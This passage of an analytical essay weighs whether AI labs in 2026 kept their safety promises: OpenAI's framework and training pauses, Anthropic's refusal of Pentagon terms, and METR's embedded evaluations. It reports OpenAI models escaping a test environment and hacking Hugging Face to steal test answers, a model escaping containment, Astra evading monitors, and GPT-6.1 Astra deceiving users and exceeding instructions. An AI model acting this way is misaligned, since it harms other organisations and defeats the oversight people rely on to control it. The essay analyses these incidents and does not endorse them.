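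OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law required. It had applied only the framework's "relevant parts" to the new document. California's requirement that OpenAI follow its official framework may no longer cover promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could still violate the ban on misleading statements by falsely claiming to have kept such a promise, but that would be a different case from the one The Midas Project tried to start.

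There are also innocent reasons for a separate document. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or \$1 billion in damage, but OpenAI designed the Preparedness Framework around harms many times larger. The new document also covers OpenAI's obligations under the European Union's code of practice. A company subject to several laws may sensibly want one document that uses their definitions.

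OpenAI didn't make its existing thresholds vaguer either. In September 2026 it was still using its April 2025 definition of Critical cyber abilities. After SB 53 took effect, Anthropic did remove its promise to pause, but by then it had a separate document for California, so the fear of a fine probably wasn't the reason. So far, the labs seem to have separated their legal duties from their more demanding promises without making those promises vaguer. This still leaves the demanding promises largely unenforceable under SB 53, much as vaguer wording would have.

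Companies sometimes support stricter laws. In August 2026, OpenAI called for SB 53 to be strengthened, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert told Fortune that a tougher law might also hold back OpenAI's competitors, and that supporting one could improve OpenAI's image after its models had hacked another company.

Gallagher doubts that auditors alone can solve the problem, and the Illinois audits could share a weakness with those in the White House accord, which check companies against the companies' own standards. An independent expert body could instead write minimum standards under government supervision, as happens with American accounting rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that AI changes too fast for legislators to choose good technical standards. An expert body could partly address his concern because it could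 update its standards faster than a legislature. In March 2026, however, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws without adding federal requirements for safety frameworks.

### The training pauses of August 2026

The Preparedness Framework's strictest rules became relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a test environment. They had used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet, then broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to their test. Several experts told Nolan that this looked like Critical behaviour, which should have halted development. Johnston agreed, but admitted that the threshold's phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute. He also pointed out that the models had operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could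 no longer rely on its February argument about autonomy.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High, but could not rule out that an upcoming model called Astra was Critical.

News reports then differed on why OpenAI paused some training. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) linked the pause to the Hugging Face attack, while Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* also mentioned Astra's possible rating. OpenAI's posts describe several overlapping restrictions.

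| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run it had held back |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
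| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The claim that OpenAI paused a training run over a Critical rating is only partly true. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it began the two-week pause because of the Hugging Face attack. The restrictions of 7 August did follow from the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). For the longer hold on the largest run, OpenAI gave both the attack and a possible Critical rating as background. It did not rate any model Critical until September.

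OpenAI never fully stopped developing Astra. It continued work that met the new security rules, which the framework arguably allowed because the company had by then specified stricter controls. But it had not published a Critical standard in advance, so outsiders couldn't check the controls against one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still described a revision of the framework as planned. The company had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so the update was late, or nearly so.

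Even so, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and it reported that the precautions delayed its research. Some online commenters whom 刘 cites suspected marketing or wondered whether labs would start using safety to explain disappointing training runs. An outsider can't easily rule out either possibility. But the attack did happen, and a company that has just lost control of its models would probably tighten security even without a framework.

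OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model's safeguards sufficient, not because a rival had released a less safe model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into prohibited hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. When OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking nearby systems, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to. The framework let OpenAI's leaders decide whether that was acceptable.

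### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The launch had been planned for October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back with them.

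The decision had a commercial cost. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and had launched two other models the week before, so it gave up only the extra sales from an upgrade. It might also recover some of the cost by retraining the model or reusing what it had learned, which would make this a reducible cost in Quek's terms.

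The cancellation was a costly signal only if a careless lab would have released the same model. Customers don't want software that lies to them and uses their apps without permission, so a lab that cared only about profit might have held the model back too. OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution after the Hugging Face attack. On 20 September another of its models had escaped from a restricted training environment, and OpenAI had paused training again, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. A third embarrassing incident, caused by a model it already knew to be deceptive, could have been very expensive.

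The earlier example of keepers and opportunists shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose an observer thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be either, and that keepers would cancel such a model 90% of the time. If opportunists would cancel it 60% of the time to protect their business, the cancellation raises the chance that OpenAI is a keeper from 50% to only 60%. If opportunists would cancel it just 10% of the time, because customers would never notice the faults, the chance rises to 90%. Customers would probably have noticed a model exceeding its instructions but might have missed some of the deception, so the actual chance is probably somewhere between these two figures.

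The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it. That is slight evidence that it wasn't a publicity stunt, although companies do sometimes leak good news.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the model also fits the Preparedness Framework reasonably well. The safeguards for a model with dangerous cyber abilities can depend on evidence that it rarely deceives people, even though deception is not one of the framework's three tracked areas. Without that evidence, the model needs stronger outside controls or more training. The explanation would have been more useful if OpenAI had said how often the model deceived people, what rate it would have accepted and when it had chosen that limit. Without those details, outsiders know that OpenAI was willing to cancel a model but can't use the decision to predict which one it would cancel next.

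## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to let the US military use its Claude models for anything lawful. Anthropic had never allowed the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human. Anthropic refused to drop this promise, and the government tried to stop federal agencies and military contractors from dealing with it. Anthropic faced a far larger penalty for keeping this promise than Google, xAI and OpenAI had faced over promises they kept late or allegedly broke, since none of them had paid a fine.

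### The two uses

Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and that by early 2026 it was the only large language model authorised on the department's classified networks. In late 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to a new platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Its terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

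In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each refusal. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and thought the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought today's AI was too unreliable. He thought such weapons might become critical to national defence, and offered to help make the technology reliable enough. Anthropic could therefore lift the weapons restriction in good faith one day, and outsiders would have to trust its judgement that the models were ready.

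Both restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military could phone for an exception. So outsiders can verify that Anthropic refused permission for these uses, but not whether the military used Claude for them.

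### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said had never before been applied to an American company. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied Claude was essential to it. On 26 February he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

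At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google, which have military contracts and also supply Anthropic with computing power. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

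The two sides were still exchanging draft contracts. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close". They never reached a deal, so it is hard to know whether Anthropic would have accepted softer wording on either restriction.

### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
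|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulating a product so that it may not work, even with good motives |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it publicly | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

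In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The second designation, which survived, lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

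On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

### What Anthropic lost and what it risked

Within days, several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, moved to drop Claude. One business partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 corporate customers asked Anthropic about the risks of doing business with it.

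The largest estimate of Anthropic's losses from the designation is a forecast. Reuters reported that Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars, but in evidence before Judge Lin, the company estimated that it would lose "multiple billions" in 2026 revenue if all the penalties took effect. Lin had suspended the penalties in her case on 26 March. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen and that its federal contracts were still in place. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had protected the company in the meantime. Anthropic still warned investors in its share prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

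The more Anthropic expected to lose by refusing, the stronger the evidence that it was sincere. Suppose it was sure to lose its Pentagon agreement, worth up to \$200 million, and that the full penalties would cost another \$3 billion. If it saw a 40% chance that Hegseth would carry out his threat, and a 50% chance that the courts would then stop him in time, its expected loss was \$200 million plus \$600 million, or \$800 million. If it thought he was probably bluffing and gave the threat only a 5% chance, its expected loss was \$275 million, and its refusal reveals less about its sincerity.

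Anthropic did hold its position after the government acted against it, which is better evidence. But accepting the terms might not have helped by then. The government told Lin it feared Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, and she took this as a concession that agreeing would not have saved the company. Michael's friendly email of 4 March suggests otherwise.

### Could an insincere company have done the same?

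Anthropic's refusal was unusually easy to observe. Nobody outside OpenAI could measure how much computing power its alignment team received, but observers didn't have to take Anthropic's word that it had refused, because the Pentagon angrily said so in public.

An insincere company could have taken the easier option of leaving its public principles alone and accepting the Pentagon's wording in a confidential contract, perhaps with some reassuring safeguards attached. Amodei accused OpenAI of something similar in an internal memo that later leaked. OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the government broke with Anthropic, and Amodei called the deal's agreed "safety layer" "safety theater". That is a competitor's opinion, but it shows what kind of compromise Anthropic thought was available.

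A quiet compromise became harder once newspapers began covering the dispute in January. Anthropic's staff would have noticed a retreat, and many of them had joined because of the company's reputation for responsibility. Even a company acting only in its own interest might then have decided that giving in would hurt it more than refusing.

The refusal also brought Anthropic allies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, former military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google, whom Anthropic would presumably like to hire. It is unclear how many recruits or customers Anthropic gained from the refusal, and its revenue growth had other possible causes, such as better models. For the refusal to pay for itself in the example above, the gains would have had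 to be worth between \$275 million and \$800 million. Gains that large are conceivable for a company about to sell shares to the public, so the refusal is good evidence of sincerity but not proof.

The courts' disagreement also affects how strongly Anthropic's refusal signals its commitment. If Lin is right that the government was punishing public criticism, Anthropic might have kept its promise and lost only the contract by refusing in private. Part of the penalty was then for speaking out, which also brought it admirers. If the appeals court is right, any refusal would have drawn the penalty, so the refusal itself is a stronger signal.

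### The government's case

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argues that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk, even if it never intends sabotage. The appeals court accepted much of this argument. Anthropic cannot switch off a model the military already has, but it trains each new version, and the court wrote that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

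The Pentagon's worry is practical as well as constitutional. A commander defending a ship against a swarm of drones may need software that fires faster than a person can approve each shot. If nobody is sure whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare, the commander can't wait for a software company to interpret its contract. From the Pentagon's point of view, Anthropic was also demanding control over a problem that didn't exist, since the Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either refused purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

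The Pentagon's objections are good reasons to buy from another supplier, but weaker reasons to stop unrelated companies from buying Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. Declining to sell a product also differs from vetoing a military decision, because the government can still carry out the decision with another supplier's product. And "lawful" is a weak limit where Congress has not yet considered what AI makes possible, as with the purchase of personal data.

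### Keeping one promise and dropping another

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its scaling policy two days before it refused Hegseth. The same leaders made both decisions, so a change of management can't explain why the company kept one promise and not the other.

Anthropic only had to leave a contract unsigned to keep the Pentagon promise. It could do that regardless of what its rivals did, and could roughly estimate the loss. A pause has no fixed end, and how much it would set Anthropic back depends on how fast competitors move in the meantime. Anthropic could still build leading models after losing the Pentagon as a customer, but perhaps not after a long pause.

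Rivals weakened the purpose of both promises. OpenAI's deal meant that the military could get advanced AI elsewhere, so Anthropic's refusal may have prevented very little. Still, a promise not to take part in something keeps much of its purpose when others take part, whereas by Anthropic's reasoning in version 3.0, a promise to pause loses most of its purpose when others continue.

A less flattering possible explanation is that Anthropic keeps promises when breaking them would be humiliating. Hegseth's deadline would have made any concession a public surrender, while Anthropic could revise its pause promise through its own procedure, with its own explanation, at a time it chose. An example of Anthropic keeping to a specific refusal despite serious consequences, before any journalist knew about it, would help to separate the two explanations.

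### Google's weapons pledge

Even a specific refusal can be temporary, as Google's was. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. That October it also stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to \$10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

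Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for AI leadership and more complex geopolitics. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law but no longer ruled out weapons.

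Some employees and human rights groups objected. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 7% of its market value the next day, but it had just reported disappointing cloud revenue, so the fall is weak evidence of how investors viewed the decision to drop the pledge. Five months later Google won a Pentagon agreement as large as Anthropic's. Dropping the pledge did Google no obvious harm and may have helped it win business.

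Google made its pledge during a staff revolt and dropped it almost seven years later, when the pressure had faded and military customers had become more attractive. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at the height of a public fight. Its restrictions will face a different test if the fight ends and a friendlier official offers a large contract for the same uses.

### What to infer about Anthropic's other promises

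Downs and Jones argued that when a state breaks a promise, it mainly damages trust in its similar promises. If that is right, keeping a promise should mainly build trust in similar promises, so the refusal is a reason to believe Anthropic when it rules out a particular use or customer. Amodei says Anthropic also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, although that decision suited its public case for restricting China's access to chips.

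The refusal should do much more to convince observers that Anthropic would give up a customer to keep a promise than that it would delay a model while a competitor was catching up. Losing a customer reduces its income, but losing its lead could end its influence over how AI develops, and its leaders give that influence as a reason for the company to exist. It would be a mistake to trust all of Anthropic's promises equally more because of the refusal, or to cite the abandoned pause commitment as proof that the refusal was a publicity stunt.

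Other labs' promises about military use may have become less believable, even if those labs are sincere. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic must agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. A lab that would turn down a \$200 million contract on principle might not risk billions. Everyone who relies on its promise now knows that the government may force it to make that choice.

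## The 2026 pledges to slow development and the evaluators who check them

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that the world might need more time, but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing such research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they made no commitments of their own.

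The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI after his team struggled to get computing power, signed as an Anthropic employee. John Schulman, who took over that team's research and later left OpenAI too, wrote that the statement would help establish common knowledge that the labs might need to coordinate. Common knowledge matters because, as Kreps and Wilson argued, behaviour can depend on what rivals think the others believe. A lab that privately favours a slowdown may keep racing because it assumes nobody would join it, and a public list of names makes that assumption harder to hold. But the list doesn't make racing less profitable. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

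### What the chief executives endorsed

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in a coordinated swarm. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He thought that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

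His plan had three steps:

- each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones

Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step, letting outsiders watch it, which is a much weaker promise than slowing down. Amodei proposed that companies slow down together, and only by as much as their lead over China allowed. He also specified that pacing did not mean halting training.

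Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

| Who | What he wrote that day | What he undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | Nothing about pace, though he said in an interview that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 |
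| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was correct but "the details need working through" | Nothing |

Berkowitz concluded that industry moguls had "vowed to limit themselves", but their quoted words don't support that. A chief executive can agree that the industry should slow down and keep the same training schedule without breaking his word. Altman's decision to postpone the share sale came closest to a concrete step, and he explained it by saying that OpenAI had too much safety work to do. But companies also postpone share sales for financial reasons, and staying private doesn't slow model training.

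Among the endorsers, OpenAI had already reinterpreted its promise of computing power for alignment, and xAI had missed its own deadline for a safety framework. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, although Berkowitz wrote that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Musk founded xAI the same year, and it released its first model, Grok, that November.

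Musk did not technically break with the pause letter, because its six months had ended before Grok came out, and Grok was weaker than GPT-4. But he had no model near the letter's limit when he signed, so he gave up nothing by asking others to stop there, and his signature was weak evidence that he would slow down himself. His 2026 endorsement would have been harder to act on, because by then he had a leading lab to slow down, but he attached no action to it, so it wasn't much better evidence.

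### David Sacks's dare

David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, replied late that night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture here means getting rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

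Sacks was right to ask for actions, but inaction would have been weaker evidence of insincerity than he suggested. RogerDearnaley gives an example in a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose Anthropic thinks that powerful AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. It would then sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to stop alone, because the rival would then take the lead.

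A company that only wanted to hold back its competitors would say the same thing. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that sincere labs would slow down alone 20% of the time and insincere ones 5%. The chance that the lab is sincere falls only from 50% to 46% if it doesn't slow down, but rises to 80% if it does. Observers would therefore have learned much more from a lab that acted on the dare than from one that ignored it.

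### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs hold most of the evidence about their own conduct, as Amodei conceded in his September essay. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights his admission that Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators are supposed to fix this by working inside the company, where they check whether it keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models.

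In the incentive condition described earlier, evaluators raise d, the chance that somebody notices a breach. Suppose a lab would lose the equivalent of two and a half years of being believed if a breach became public. If outsiders have a 30% chance of finding out, an opportunist will break its promise for any gain worth more than nine months of being believed. If evaluators raise the chance to 80%, the gain must be worth more than two years. Evaluators don't change the penalty itself, so their work only deters breaches if other people react to what they report.

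Anthropic began to keep its promise fairly quickly. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR evaluators had company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic was also working, on more limited terms, with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

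The promise was somewhat shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for months and METR staff had started their largest assessment there on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. But the essay did add new commitments, to make the access ongoing and to extend it to the company's training processes.

METR decides what to conclude and publish, and Anthropic has no veto, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can require METR to remove non-public information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. This right to disclose is valuable because without it readers could not tell a report that found nothing alarming from one whose most alarming findings had been removed.

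OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire develop methods for understanding what happens inside models. Each group agreed the scope of its work with OpenAI. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. A delay could matter a lot if it meant that a critical report came out after the model's release, as the safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

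Having four assessors helps because if one softens its findings to stay on good terms with OpenAI, another may not. But if their scopes don't overlap, each will be the only outsider looking at its part of the company, and nobody will be able to contradict it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. It held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

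METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. News organisations, including AP (2026), widely reported the headline figure.

The estimate relied mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress or because its models were less tuned to the tests.

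This uncertainty makes a promise to keep to a particular pace hard to check. Suppose Anthropic had promised to improve its models no more than one and a half times as fast as before. METR's main figure of 1.9 would suggest a breach, but Anthropic could point to an analysis that gave 1.1. The uncertainty remained even after eleven weeks with far better access than any regulator or customer has. A promise about a specific act, such as not starting a training run before a certain date, would be much easier to check.

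METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

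METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling of the pace, so the public wording put the company below the threshold when its own analysis suggested it might be at it. The wording was technically true, since the estimate was 1.97, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

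METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, so the understatement was much less serious than it could have been. Still, its discovery is the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators can catch something outsiders would miss, because only somebody who had read both versions could have noticed the difference.

Anthropic may respond to such criticism even though METR can't force it to. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the part's conclusion was not adequately supported. METR then published an updated review, expecting Anthropic to change the public report. Five days after METR's November findings, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. The findings may also have influenced that announcement, although the company had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

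### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This reason is sensible and arguably serves safety, because publishing the methods behind a rapid acceleration could speed up the race that everyone was offering to slow down. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same reason.

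METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't weigh it themselves. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same evidence might therefore have reached a different conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the findings to mean that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year. Readers without access to the redacted evidence can't check whether it makes that more or less likely.

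Readers once had to trust Anthropic's summary of its own research, and now they have to trust METR's summary of that research. This is an improvement if METR is more independent than Anthropic, which not everyone accepts.

### How independent the evaluators are

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

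Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its November findings. METR announced then that most of its best evidence was missing, which an evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have done. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because METR also supported Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. We don't yet know what either party would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic wanted to release it.

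The objection that evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors represent a government agency that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR can report a breach but can't punish it.

Anthropic could end the arrangement, but would struggle to do so quietly. METR would presumably tell people, who would wonder what the evaluators had been about to find. Gradual restrictions are a bigger worry. A company could answer questions more slowly, redact a little more each time or steer evaluators towards its better-run teams, and no single step would justify a public protest. Cripps and colleagues described a similar process, in which a player with a good reputation can gradually let its conduct slip.

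EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that access isn't enough without expertise and tests that other people can repeat. Outsiders can't repeat an assessment built on confidential data, so the nearest substitute would be a second group of evaluators with the same access.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, a month before its agreements with outside assessors, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) includes both sides' accounts of the dispute.

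OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

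Outsiders can't tell from this who was right. A company that handles dangerous technology needs rules about sensitive information, and employees who care about safety can still break them. But a company that wanted to punish inconvenient disclosures would probably cite the same rules. OpenAI would have been more convincing if it had let an independent person read the investigation and report whether the evidence supported its conclusions.

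The dismissals could make evaluators less useful even if OpenAI's account is correct. An engineer who notices a skipped test may not tell an assessor if they believe three colleagues lost their jobs over something similar. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling staff exactly what they may share with the four assessors and promising not to discipline anyone for sharing it. The assessors could easily check whether OpenAI kept that promise.

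### The six-week training delay

Anthropic did something that resembled slowing down when it postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei disclosed the delay in his second essay, published on 30 November. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic might extend it.

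Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic, besides pausing the general release of new frontier models, had moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work. It was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on better models. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

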